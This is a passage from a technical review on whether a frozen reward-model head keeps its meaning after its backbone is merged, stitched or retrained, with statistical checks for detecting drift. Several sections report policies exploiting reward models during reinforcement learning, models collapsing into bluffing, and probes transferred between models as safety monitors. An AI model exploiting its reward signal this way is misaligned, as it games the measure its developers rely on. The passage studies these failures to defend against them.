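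In an experiment with a quarter of the training labels reversed, the averaged weights reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than averaged scores did and ranked new kinds of summaries better. A frozen head would lose part of this protection, because the second factor of p comes from averaging the heads. Even WARM can't remove a bias that every run learns, such as the preference for length that Ramé and colleagues give as an example.

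Merging can also combine heads trained for different goals. *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) averaged value models, which predict final rewards as PPO's critic does. One value model might predict helpfulness and another harmlessness, with the user choosing the proportions. The merged model is meant to score a mixture of the two, so it would fail if it still scored only one of them.

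These value models guide a language model by multiplying the probability of each possible next token by e^(γV), where V is the token's estimated value and γ sets the strength of the guidance. Xie and colleagues found that merged value models usually led to rewards at least as high as a weighted average of the rewards from the separate models. A few results fell slightly below that average when the goals were faithfulness and summary quality. Merging also nearly matched averaging the separate models' predictions, with a fraction of the computation.

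Xie and colleagues expect a merged value model to rank responses much as averaged predictions would, though perhaps on a different scale. The scale matters here because doubling every V has the same effect as doubling γ.

### Merged scores under reinforcement learning

The merges that keep a frozen head on a partly foreign backbone have not been tried in reinforcement learning, which is the hardest test. Lin et al. and Li et al. both left it out, citing its sensitivity to settings and their limited computing resources. The two groups that did run this test merged only models, or parts of models, that had gone through reward training.

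| Study | What it merges | Final head | Use of the merged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | A reward model and a language model | Frozen | Best-of-16 |
| Li and colleagues | A text reward model and a vision model | Frozen | Best-of-8 |
| Ramé and colleagues | Several reward models | Averaged | Best-of-N and reinforcement learning |
| Fu and Xue | Parts of one reward model | Frozen during the merge | Reinforcement learning |
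| Xie and colleagues | Value models for different goals | Averaged | Guiding a language model's output |

Ramé and colleagues tested WARM by training policies to summarise Reddit posts and scoring the summaries with a larger reward model that took no part in training. The scores rose at first, then collapsed as the policies learned to exploit the reward model they were trained on. Averaging more reward models delayed the collapse and raised the peak score, although the peak was no higher with ten models than with six. A policy trained with six averaged models beat the best policy trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time, as judged by the language model that had also labelled the training data. The figure therefore measures agreement with that labeller, not directly with people.

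*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) came closer to testing a frozen head. Fu and Xue copied the feed-forward part of a language model's layers to make eight "experts" per layer. One, the shared expert, is always active, while a small router chooses among the other seven for each token. After training this network on preferences, they merged the experts in each layer into a single feed-forward part. The shared expert had a weight of 0.75, and the other seven divided the remaining 0.25 in proportions fitted on 1,000 preference pairs. Everything else, including the head, stayed fixed during this step.

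The reward head kept its weights while the backbone beneath it changed. This change was milder than the one in DogeRM, because every expert had trained with the same head and the fitting step set the proportions to suit that head.

Fu and Xue then trained policies with PPO and scored their responses with a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. With an ordinary reward model based on TinyLlama-1.1B, the gold score rose early and then collapsed. With the merged models, it peaked higher and stayed well above the ordinary model's result, though it still declined after the peak. The merged models trained with four or six active experts also generally outperformed WARM in this setting. However, these reward models were weak. The six-expert version ranked only 58% to 61% of the pairs correctly on three preference datasets. The gold model was also trained on the same preference data,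 so it may share some of their mistakes.

The comparison before and after merging is the most informative for a frozen head. With six active experts, the merged model ranked pairs more accurately than the unmerged one on all three datasets. During PPO, its gold score also peaked higher but then declined, while the unmerged model's generally kept rising. With four active experts, the merged model reached high gold scores sooner and kept them fairly steady. A merge can therefore improve a head's accuracy on test pairs and still make its score easier to exploit, which best-of-16 results like DogeRM's can't rule out.

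## Attaching a reward head to a different network by stitching

Merging requires two networks with the same architecture and usually the same pretraining. Stitching requires neither, so it could move a reward head from a Llama backbone to a Qwen one. The procedure has three steps:

1. Freeze the old reward model and the new backbone.
2. Run the same texts through both, and fit a map S from the new representation h′ to the representation h that the head expects.
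3. Discard the old backbone and score new texts with r = w·S(h′) + b.

S is normally affine, because a more powerful map could do the missing layers' work itself.

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 to compare the representations of image networks, and Bansal and colleagues developed it further in 2021 as a measure of similarity. No published study appears to have stitched a frozen reward head onto another network, so the available evidence comes from image classifiers, probes and the word-predicting layers of language models.

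### Two ways to fit the map

Direct matching makes the mapped vector as close as possible to the old one, by minimising the average of

‖S(h′) − h‖²

This is realignment applied to a different network, so it needs no labels.

Task-loss matching ignores h and trains S to make the final output correct. For a reward head, it minimises the average of

−log σ(w·S(h′_c) − w·S(h′_r))

over labelled preference pairs, where h′_c and h′_r are the new backbone's vectors for the preferred and rejected responses.

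In the earlier example, the head scores only quality, and (quality, length) is (2, 1) for response X and (1, 3) for response Y. If the new backbone stores the same two numbers in the opposite order, direct matching swaps them back, so X still scores 2 and Y still scores 1.

Now suppose a developer trains the map on preferences from people who favoured longer responses. The map learns to put length in the position that the head uses for quality. X then scores 1 and Y scores 3, although the head's weights haven't changed.

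The same trick works for any linear reward. For any weights v on the new representation, the matrix M = wvᵀ/‖w‖² gives

w·Mh′ = v·h′

Task-loss matching with a linear reward head is therefore equivalent to training a new reward head on the new backbone. Replacing the old head's weight vector w with a random vector would allow the same accuracy. High accuracy on preference pairs shows that the new backbone supports a good reward head, but not that the old head kept its meaning.

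### A new task through an old classifier

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that this happens easily in image classifiers. In one experiment they froze a classifier of handwritten digits, inserted a map between two of its layers and trained the map with every label shifted by one, so that a 7 was labelled 8. When they inserted the map in the later layers, the network gave the shifted answers about as accurately as it had originally given the right ones. The equivalent for a reward model would be a map trained on reversed preferences, which would make the old head give higher scores to the responses it used to score lower.

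They also tried maps between unrelated tasks. The table shows results for maps placed just before the receiving network's final linear layer, the closest match to a reward head.

| Source of the new vectors | Frozen final layer | Accuracy after stitching | Receiving network's accuracy on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in ten classes | Birdsong classifier | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Clusters of random noise | ImageNet classifier | 100% | 76.1% |
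| Photographs with altered textures | ImageNet classifier | 49.2% | 76.1% |

Smith and colleagues made the noise, which had no content, by drawing a random centre for each class and scattering points around it, so the map only had to send each cluster to a different output. Accuracy fell when they spread the points more widely in a similar experiment on digits. The altered photographs did worst, probably because the network that supplied those vectors separated the classes poorly; its own accuracy was only 56.2%. Accuracy after task-loss matching therefore depends largely on how well the new representation separates the labelled classes.

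### Distant layers and unfamiliar vectors

An earlier result had raised doubts about task-loss matching. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small image classifiers and stitched all 256 ordered pairs, trying every combination of blocks. Accuracy was high whenever the sending layer was at least as deep as the receiving one, relative to each network's length, so even a layer near the end of one network could feed a layer near the start of another. They had expected each layer to fit only one or two layers of the other network.

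Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the networks may retain more detail about the image than people assume, or that the map may produce unrealistic vectors that still lead to the right answer. They compared the map's vectors with ones from direct matching, and the distances usually supported the second explanation, but not strongly enough to be conclusive.

They also stitched untrained networks with random weights as a control. Accuracy was mostly low, as it should be, but it could be high at the earliest layers when the sending network was random and at the latest layers when the receiving network was. This makes the control weak for a reward head, which receives its input at the last possible layer. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also proposes stitching from a random network to measure unwanted learning by the map. For a reward head, a random backbone would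 show whether the map is too powerful, but not whether it has learned length instead of quality.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared the two losses directly. They trained ten ResNets and ten vision transformers on the same images, then checked whether each method could identify matching layers. A layer's best match should be itself within the same network, and the layer at the same position in a different network.

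| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, judged by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Task-loss matching often rated a different layer as a better match for a given layer than the layer itself. Direct matching never made this mistake, but it did little better than chance when matching layers between two transformers.

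To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to recognise vectors unlike those the layer normally produces. Task-loss matching mostly produced unfamiliar vectors, which the detector could often separate perfectly from normal ones. This sometimes happened even when training started from the identity map. Direct matching produced familiar vectors whenever its accuracy was high.

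A detector of this kind might miss the problem in a reward head. Each step of plain gradient descent on the preference loss changes M by a multiple of w(h′_c − h′_r)ᵀ, so it moves the mapped vectors only along w. In a 4,096-dimensional representation, their components in the 4,095 directions orthogonal to w stay the same, so the vectors can look almost normal even when the score measures something new.

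Balogh and Jelasity still consider failed task-loss matching useful evidence that two networks are incompatible. Similarly, if even a map trained on preferences can't rank new pairs well, a linear head on that backbone probably can't either.

### Direct matching can also use the wrong cue

Direct matching is safer, but it depends on the texts used to fit the map. Like refitting a head, it can substitute length for quality if the two are correlated in those texts and the new backbone represents length but not quality.

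Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found this weakness in image classifiers. They added a pixel to each image whose colour revealed the class. Neither network had seen such pixels in training, but the maps learned to use them under every loss tested, including direct matching.

Their remedy tests whether the receiving network depends on something that the sending network ignores:

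1. Record the sending network's vector for an ordinary image.
2. Start from random noise and adjust it until the sending network gives almost the same vector.
3. Fit the map on these artificial images, using the receiving network's own responses to them as targets.
4. Test the stitched network on ordinary images.

If the receiving network uses information that the sending network ignores, it will respond differently to the artificial image and the original. The map then has no consistent target to learn, and the stitched network does badly on ordinary images.

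In one test, the sending network had learned to classify images by the coloured pixel, while the receiving network had learned from the ordinary images. Standard stitching made the two look highly similar in the deep layers, but under the new method their similarity fell to chance. The new method also greatly reduced the use of unfamiliar pixels. The new method doesn't help when the map trains on fixed class labels or preference labels, because the training then doesn't use the receiving network's responses.

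These experiments covered only image classifiers. Text is harder to adjust gradually because it consists of separate tokens. A developer could instead look for pairs of real responses that the new backbone represents almost identically but the old reward model scores very differently. No affine map of reasonable size can separate such a pair.

### Good maps in both directions

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (January 2026) proves that a good map in one direction isn't enough to show that two representations are similar. If network 2's head makes the best possible use of its representation, a perfect map from network 1 to network 2 exists exactly when network 1's representation contains all the task information that network 2's does, though it may contain more. For example, applying a layer maps its input to its output, but there may be no map back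 because the layer may have discarded information.

The paper therefore divides each stitched network's accuracy by the receiving network's original accuracy, and takes the lower of the two ratios as the similarity. If a map from the new backbone to the old head preserves 98% of the accuracy and a map the other way preserves 70%, the similarity is 0.70.

A developer who just wants to move a reward head needs only the map from the new backbone to the old one. A poor map in the other direction may mean that the new backbone contains more information. However, if the task is to predict preference labels, good maps in both directions don't show that the head has kept its meaning. In the example with quality and length, both networks contain both numbers, so labels that favour length would allow perfect maps in each direction. If the task is instead to reproduce the old head's scores, one accurate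 map is enough, provided it stays accurate on the texts that matter.

### Output heads on other language models

The closest evidence from language models is more encouraging. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, trained linear classifiers on text vectors from one model, froze them, and applied them to vectors from another model through an affine map fitted by direct matching. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 5.8 percentage points across 16 combinations of models and datasets.

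The classifiers' confidence was less stable. Gorbett and Jana measured how well confidence distinguished familiar from unfamiliar text. On a dataset of question types, the AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.80 for one pair of models but rose from 0.74 to 0.92 for another. A reward head could likewise rank responses in the same order after stitching while the size of its scores changes.

Accuracy also depended on the texts used to fit the map. When Gorbett and Jana fitted it on Wikipedia articles and film reviews, the question classifier was right only 58% to 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% on its own model. Adding 128 questions from the dataset raised this to between 81% and 87%. The texts used to fit a map for a reward head should therefore include prompts and responses like those the head will score.

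Gorbett and Jana also connected one language model's backbone to another's frozen word-predicting layer. The table shows accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 25%.

| Backbone | Head taken from | Backbone with its own head | Head on its own backbone | Stitched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | 70% | 58% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 70% | 48% |
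| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-270M | 70% | 22% | 68% |
| Gemma-3-270M | Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 70% | 21% |

Accuracy depended mainly on the backbone. With so few questions, differences of ten points are uncertain, but the gap between 22% and 68% is not. With the map, Gemma's head gave answers about as good as Qwen's. It would have answered as badly as before if the map had reproduced Gemma's own vectors for these questions. The map probably didn't do so because most of the fitting data was ordinary text, on which the two models often predict the same next word, so it learned to match their shared predictions rather than Gemma's mistakes.

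A stronger backbone could likewise make a reward head's rankings more accurate but less consistent with its old scores. Merging with a mathematics model raised the same issue.

A single direction can be easier to transfer between models than a whole representation. *VERS* (2026) used affine maps to connect Qwen3 models of different sizes. A direction that reduced expressions of doubt in the 1.7-billion-weight model had a similar effect in every larger model tested, up to 235 billion weights. The study also reused, on larger models, a tool that describes the small model's internal states in words and rebuilds them from the descriptions. The rebuilt states kept 63% of the original variance on the small model, but only 33% to 39% on two larger models.

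A reward head depends on only one direction, so the first result is more relevant. But some directions transfer better than others. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved directions that make a model answer in a particular language from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. The transfer worked almost perfectly for some languages and hardly at all for others.

### Width, tokenizer and layer

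A difference in width is not a serious obstacle, because the map can turn a Qwen2.5-7B vector of 3,584 numbers into the 4,096 that a Llama-3-8B head takes as input. Networks of equal width can still need a map. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and number of layers, but *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports that ordinary probes moved between them without a map performed at chance.

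Different tokenizers make it harder to pair vectors. Gorbett and Jana matched each token in one model with the token in the other that ended at the same character or, if none did, at the nearest later one. Among 23 pairs of larger models, the share of identical tokens correlated at 0.90 with the quality of the stitched text. The pairs that stitched well shared at least 67% of their tokens, and those that failed shared at most 24%.

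This should matter less for a reward head, because it produces one number and no text. A developer can tokenize a response separately for each backbone and pair the two final vectors, as long as both are taken after the whole response. But each response gives only one useful pair, because the head learned to score only the last token. Gorbett and Jana obtained about 1.55 million pairs from 4,000 questions by using every token. For a reward head, 4,000 responses would give 4,000 pairs, barely more than the 3,585 unknowns for each output coordinate.

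The old head determines which layer the map must target, but the developer can choose which layer of the new backbone to map from. Gorbett and Jana's maps worked only from the last one or two layers. With Qwen2.5-7B under Llama's head, accuracy was 0% from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up, 67% from one block before the end and 70% from the end. With Llama under Qwen's head, accuracy was 0% until the last block.

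The middle layers may still have something in common despite these zeros. The test paired layers at similar depths and apparently sent the mapped vectors straight to the output head, which normally receives vectors from the last layer. The Gemma study moved its directions from layer 20 of one model to layer 33 of the other, which worked for some languages. For a reward head, a developer could fit a map from each of several layers and keep the one that best predicts the old scores on texts left out of the fitting.

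### Relative representations

Another approach avoids fitting a map for each new network. A relative representation describes a text by how similar it is to a fixed set of other texts, called anchors. Moschella and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023. Bakker and Louizos, who wrote the monitoring study above, measure similarity by the angle between two vectors:

s(h, a) = arccos(h·a / (‖h‖‖a‖))

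With 300 anchors, each text is represented by 300 angles, whatever the backbone's width. A probe trained on these angles in one model can therefore take its input from another model that has processed the same anchors.

For example, the vector (2, 1) lies at 27° from the anchor (1, 0) and 63° from the anchor (0, 1). Rotating all three vectors together, or doubling their length, leaves both angles the same. Doubling only their second coordinates changes both angles to 45°. Relative representations therefore remove differences in rotation and overall scale, but not uneven stretching.

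Bakker and Louizos also wanted to avoid choosing matching layers, so they joined the vectors from all of a model's layers into one long vector before measuring the angles. They tested transfer between model sizes with a probe that predicted, just before the model answered, which of two answers to a general-knowledge or academic question was correct. A probe trained on a Llama model with one billion weights reached an AUC of 94.8% on a Llama model with 70 billion, compared with 96.0% for a probe trained on the larger model. A probe trained on the larger model and applied to the smaller one performed close to chance.

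Part of this asymmetry comes from the small model. Even a probe trained on that model reached only 68.2% there, so a transferred probe had little to find. The same probe reached 94.8% when moved to the larger model, so it can't have kept the same scores. It found the correct answer, which the larger model represents more clearly. That is a good result for a monitor, but a reward head whose scores changed as much would no longer be the same reward.

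How well probes transferred between model families depended on the property they predicted. In a pool of six models, transferred probes for unsafe responses reached 86.4% on one dataset and 83.6% on another, compared with 94.9% and 87.5% for probes trained on the same model. Transferred probes that predicted whether a mathematical solution would turn out to be correct failed on GPT-OSS-20B, at 52% to 53%. A probe trained on GPT-OSS reached nearly 79%, so the information was present but the transferred probes couldn't extract it.

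An existing reward head can't use this method directly because it takes h as input, not a list of angles. A developer would have to train a second linear head to reproduce the old scores from the angles while the old backbone is still available, then freeze that head instead of the original.

The angles may also not distinguish finely enough between two responses to the same prompt, which probably have similar angles to most anchors from other prompts. Bakker and Louizos found that probes kept more than 90% of their AUC even when only about a fifth of the anchors were correctly matched between models. The probes apparently relied on the broad arrangement of the texts, which may be enough to recognise unsafe responses but not to choose between two competent answers. Including good and bad responses to the same prompt among the anchors might help, but no one seems to have tried this with reward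 models.

### The nearest work on reward models

Some studies come close to stitching a reward head. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), for example, feeds the policy's internal states into a reward model, but it retrains the reward head while keeping the reward model's backbone frozen, so the head can adapt to its new input.

*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reuses a reward model trained with one image generator to train a larger generator. This works because both generators encode images the same way. The paper does not claim that the reward model would transfer to a generator with a different encoding.

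*SteerRM* (2026) identified features for text formatting in the Skywork reward model and suppressed the same features in five other reward models that share its Llama-3.1-8B architecture. On the hardest comparisons, accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points in one model and 28.4 in another, but accuracy on easy comparisons fell more than it had in Skywork. The paper attributes the difference to how much each model's score depends on formatting. Similar representations can therefore support different rewards. A head moved by direct matching should keep its old preferences, including an unwanted preference for formatting, while a map trained on new preferences could change them.

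These reward models had all gone through reward training, so the results don't show whether an ordinary language model represents what a reward head scores. The successful transfers between language models involved topics, next words, correct answers and unsafe content, which many models learn to represent without reward training. A distinction that a model learned only because it was trained together with the reward head might not transfer.

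## Checking a transplanted head cheaply

Four checks can show whether a frozen head still measures what it did before the backbone changed. From least to most effort, they are rescoring stored texts, measuring accuracy on labelled pairs, scoring edited responses and refitting the head. All of them need the old model's scores for comparison.

### Rescoring an anchor set

An anchor set for a reward head needs several responses to each prompt, because preference training makes scores comparable only within a prompt. With 200 prompts and eight responses to each, the developer stores 1,600 scores and can compare 28 pairs per prompt without needing any labels.

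Three numbers describe most of what can change: the average score, the spread within prompts and the within-prompt correlation with the old scores. The last two use scores with each prompt's average subtracted. If k is the new spread divided by the old one and ρ is the correlation, a response that scored one unit above its prompt's old average now scores, on average, ρk units above the new one.

If k is 0.5 and ρ is 1, the scores have halved, and multiplying them by two repairs the head. If k is 1 and ρ is 0.5, the product of k and ρ is still 0.5, but three quarters of the variance within prompts is unrelated to the old scores. For normally distributed scores, the two heads would rank one pair in three differently, and no rescaling would help.

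Where a fixed cutoff matters, the developer should also count how many stored responses pass it, as in Shire and Kim's label-free check. *Honesty Is a Race* gives an example from reinforcement learning. A frozen probe separated problems with derivable answers from problems without them, and a positive score meant derivable. In the ten runs where the trained models collapsed into bluffing, the probe still separated the two kinds well, with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99. However, the average score for underivable problems was between +2 and +13, so the old cutoff at zero misclassified the typical underivable problem. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends versioning thresholds and normalisation settings with the model, as part of the reward function, which makes such errors easier to catch.

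Some rankings change even without further training. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) ran reward models of one to eight billion weights in the limited-precision arithmetic that their cryptographic proofs require. The converted models agreed with the originals on 93.5% to 99% of pairs. Most software updates change the arithmetic less than this, but the developer should still score the anchor set with the old model on both the old and the new software. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly compares two samples from one model to measure how much apparent drift is noise.

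Rescoring can't show whether a new ranking is better or worse. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, proposes measuring the share of requests whose outcome changes between versions, and notes that a change may be an improvement. It also recommends testing each update on fresh inputs from a shifted distribution as well as on a fixed set, which can't reveal changes on other kinds of text. For a head that will train a policy, the fresh inputs should include responses from partly trained policies. Label-free checks can also fail if someone designed the update to defeat them.

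A developer who buys scores from an outside provider may not know when the backbone changes. Rescoring the anchor set regularly would expose most changes. Liao and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee, a proof that a score came from the declared weights and settings. The proof takes 50 to 206 seconds to generate, so it suits audits better than training.

### Accuracy on labelled pairs

Labelled pairs show whether changed rankings made the head better or worse. The developer should test both heads on the same pairs and report each category separately. In the disposition study, fine-tuning on harmful advice changed only some of the measured traits, and a single overall score would not have shown that the change was selective.

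Public benchmarks make this check quick. RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model needs about eight minutes to score them. In most domains, the model must pick the one correct response out of four. The "Ties" domain uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among right ones, so it could also reveal random error that a transplant has added to the scores.

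### How many pairs are enough

Let a be the share of pairs that turn from right to wrong after the change, and b the share that turn from wrong to right. McNemar's test ignores the pairs on which both heads are right or both wrong, and asks whether a and b differ. The number of pairs it needs is approximately

n = (z₁√(a + b) + z₂√(a + b − (a − b)²))² / (a − b)²

where z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. With a at 8% and b at 3%,

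n = (1.96 × 0.332 + 0.84 × 0.328)² / 0.05² ≈ 343

In a sample of that size, about 27 pairs would turn wrong and 10 would turn right.

This is enough for one overall test, but not for testing every category.

| Test | Pairs per category | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One overall test | – | 343 |
| Six categories, each at the 5% level | 343 | 2,058 |
| Six categories, corrected for six tests | 530 | 3,180 |

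Without the correction, six independent tests at the 5% level have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. The correction divides the 5% by six, which raises z₁ to 2.64.

RewardBench 2 is too small for this in several domains. It has 160 prompts for precise instructions, 183 for maths and 102 for ties. With 160 prompts, the test would detect the change in the example only 48% of the time. With 183, the net loss must reach nearly eight points, rather than five, for the test to have 80% power. After the correction for six tests, even the largest domain, with 495 prompts, is too small. So a small, statistically insignificant drop in maths is weak evidence that the head still works there.

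The number of pairs needed also depends on how many rankings change in total. If 20% of pairs go from right to wrong and 15% go from wrong to right, the net loss is still five points, but the test needs about 1,100 pairs. If 8% change in each direction, accuracy stays the same and the test detects no difference, although 16% of the rankings changed. The developer should therefore report the total share of changed pairs alongside accuracy.

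### Whether accuracy predicts success in training

A reward model's benchmark accuracy is a good predictor of its performance in best-of-N sampling. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between average RewardBench 2 score and performance in choosing the best of 16 responses.

The benchmark score is a much poorer guide to reinforcement learning. Nine of the reward models came from the same lineage as the policy, were trained on similar prompts and scored between 50 and 69 on the benchmark. All nine produced almost equally good policies, with average results between 59.5 and 60.7, compared with 54.1 for the starting policy. A reward model from another lineage scored 72.9 on the benchmark, yet its policy reached only 54.5. Very low scores were still a useful warning, since a reward model that scored 6.1 brought the policy down to 38.0.

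In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Part of the reason is that training generally doesn't make a response more likely if it scores below the policy's average for that prompt, so many ranking errors do no harm.

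Suppose the policy's average score on a prompt is 1.0, and the reward model gives the better response 0.2 and the worse one 0.6. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but the "harm-aware" accuracy that Shang and colleagues propose doesn't, because both scores are below average and so neither response is likely to gain probability. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted improvement better, but its correlations were also below 0.4. They measured true quality with ArmoRM, which is itself an imperfect reward model.

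Generative reward models, which have no head to transplant, show the same problem. *R-Align* (2026) compared two with similar benchmark accuracy. One steadily improved the policy trained with it, while the other caused the policy's performance to collapse even as the reward kept rising. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), policies reached a higher peak rating when the judge had been trained, but one of them later fell below a policy that used the untrained judge.

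Tests closer to the intended use may do better. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) found that the more accurate of two reward models also trained the better search agent, though two models are too few to establish a pattern. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores correlate more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks.

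Before starting reinforcement learning, a developer can measure the variance of the head's reward on a fixed sample from the starting policy, preferably within each prompt. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this for probes used as rewards, because they found that accuracy and calibration weren't enough to predict successful training. A probe could classify test examples well and still give nearly the same reward to everything the policy wrote.

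### Edits that change one thing

Controlled edits can reveal differences between heads that agree on ordinary pairs. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of edits to the pairs in RewardBench, including paraphrases, typos and extra spaces around punctuation. None of these should change which response is better, but all ten leading reward models they tested became substantially less accurate. Of the seven models with a classifier output, the one most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 kinds of edits. Some edits hardly affected accuracy but changed the scores a lot, which could destabilise reinforcement learning.

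In RewardBench's maths pairs, the preferred response always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the rejected one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. Lin and colleagues reported their largest gains from merging on these pairs, so testing the merged model with the formats swapped would show how much of the gain depends on the box.

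Edits can also introduce a real flaw and leave the style alone. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built 1,203 pairs of good and flawed responses. For 784 of them, on law, policy and compliance, a language model rewrote a good answer to add one flaw while keeping its length and structure. The flawed versions were on average only 1% longer. Eight reward models preferred the good response in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs, but accuracy varied widely by type of flaw. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, for example, was right on every pair in one category of broken reasoning but on only 21% of pairs where the rewrite had removed necessary caveats.

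None of these reward models had a transplanted head, so if a transplanted head fails such a test, the weakness may predate the transplant.

*DynaCF* (2026) tests for length by shortening redundant passages while keeping the main answer, and for format by standardising headings, lists and emphasis. It rejects edits that share too few tokens with the original, and sets stricter limits for maths and code, where a small change can make an answer wrong. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had two language models rate whether a sample of edits made only the intended change. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses a simpler test, which puts the same prefix in front of both responses.

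A language model asked to rewrite a response usually changes more than the instruction asked for. *RATE* (2024) reduces this problem by rewriting twice. Suppose a response scores 2.0, a longer rewrite scores 2.6, and a second rewrite that restores the original length scores 2.3. Both rewrites carry the language model's own style, so the 0.3 difference between them is a better estimate of the effect of length than the 0.6 difference between the original and the longer rewrite.

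For each edit, the developer can divide the change in score by the head's typical spread within prompts, then compare the old and new heads. If the difference between the heads has a standard deviation of 1 across edits, detecting an average difference of 0.3 takes

(1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 87

edits. This is far fewer than the 343 labelled pairs, because the size of a change in score carries more information than a right or wrong ranking. The main weakness of this check is that it covers only the properties and confounds that someone thought to edit.

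### Refitting the head

If the rankings have changed, refitting the head can show whether the new model has lost the information behind the old scores or still carries it in a form the old head doesn't score correctly. The developer fits a new linear head to the old scores on part of the anchor set and tests it on the rest. A poor match suggests that the information is lost only if the developer had enough texts to fit a head with thousands of weights.

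Fitting a separate head to preference labels shows what the new backbone can support. Labels from a language model can be cheap. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used linear probes on a frozen model as rewards, fitting them with 3,766 GPT-4o labels that cost about $2.43. Those labels answered narrow questions from a marking scheme, and human preference labels would cost much more. The new head also has to be tested with the same edits as the frozen head, because a head fitted to preferences can learn to reward length instead of quality.

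Retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy in Duan's study of probes, and realignment often did too. Shire and Kim describe another study that followed frozen probes through the supervised, preference and reinforcement-learning stages of two models. Most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes appeared after the supervised stage, but realigned probes sometimes did worse than refitted ones, or even worse than frozen ones. A refitted head is therefore a better benchmark than a realigned head for judging the frozen one.

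Misreading and loss can also occur together, as they did in some of the models that Laubrock tested.

### Reading the results together

| Likely cause | Ranking within prompts | Accuracy on labelled pairs | Edits, compared with the old head | Head refitted to the old scores | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale change | Same | Same | All effects change by the same factor | Good match | Reset the cutoff, rescale the scores or adjust β |
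| Misread property | Changed | Usually lower | The property counts for less | Good match | Use the refitted head, or realign |
| Lost property | Changed | Usually lower | The property counts for less | Poor match | Score with the old backbone |
| Different property | Changed | Lower, the same or higher | A confound counts for more | Good or poor match | Don't train a policy on it |
| Same property, judged better | Changed | Higher | The property counts for more, confounds don't | Often a partial match | Treat it as a new reward model |

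The table applies only if the changes are larger than the noise measured on the old model. If a scale change affects some prompts more than others, the factor in the first row will vary between prompts.

A single rotation can make a head both misread the old property and reward a different one. In the rotation example, the head gave less weight to quality and began to reward length. The edits show whether the head now rewards a confound, and the refitted head shows whether the old property is still recoverable. When both are true, refitting to the old scores should repair the head, and repeating the edits will confirm the repair.

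No one has tested this table as a whole on reward heads, and the evidence for distinguishing misread information from lost information comes mainly from probes.

### Alternatives to reusing the head

A developer can also avoid the problem by scoring with the old backbone. This adds little overhead if the reward model is separate from the policy, because the reward model can stay as it is. The overhead matters when one backbone is meant to serve as both.

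| Option | Main cost | The head's meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Switch adapters off when scoring | One extra pass through the backbone per response | Unchanged |
| Keep a frozen copy of the old backbone | The extra pass, plus memory for a second backbone | Unchanged |
| Retrain the head | Labels or stored scores, a new fit and new checks after each update | May change |
| Train the backbone to stay compatible | A more constrained backbone, which may perform worse | Roughly kept, if the constraint works |

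Switching off a LoRA adapter gives exactly the old representation without a second copy of the model in memory, as in *Efficient RLHF*, but this works only if the adapter is separate and contains all the changes. Once the developer has merged the adapter or fine-tuned every weight, getting the old representation requires a frozen copy of the original model.

Two recent systems score outputs during reinforcement learning with probes on a frozen copy of the model. One, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct or retract its own false claims. Its probes judged each correction from the activations of the original model, not the one in training. Computing the rewards for 300 steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for a large language model with web search as the judge. The drawback is that the frozen copy needs extra memory,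 about 24 GB for 12 billion 16-bit weights.

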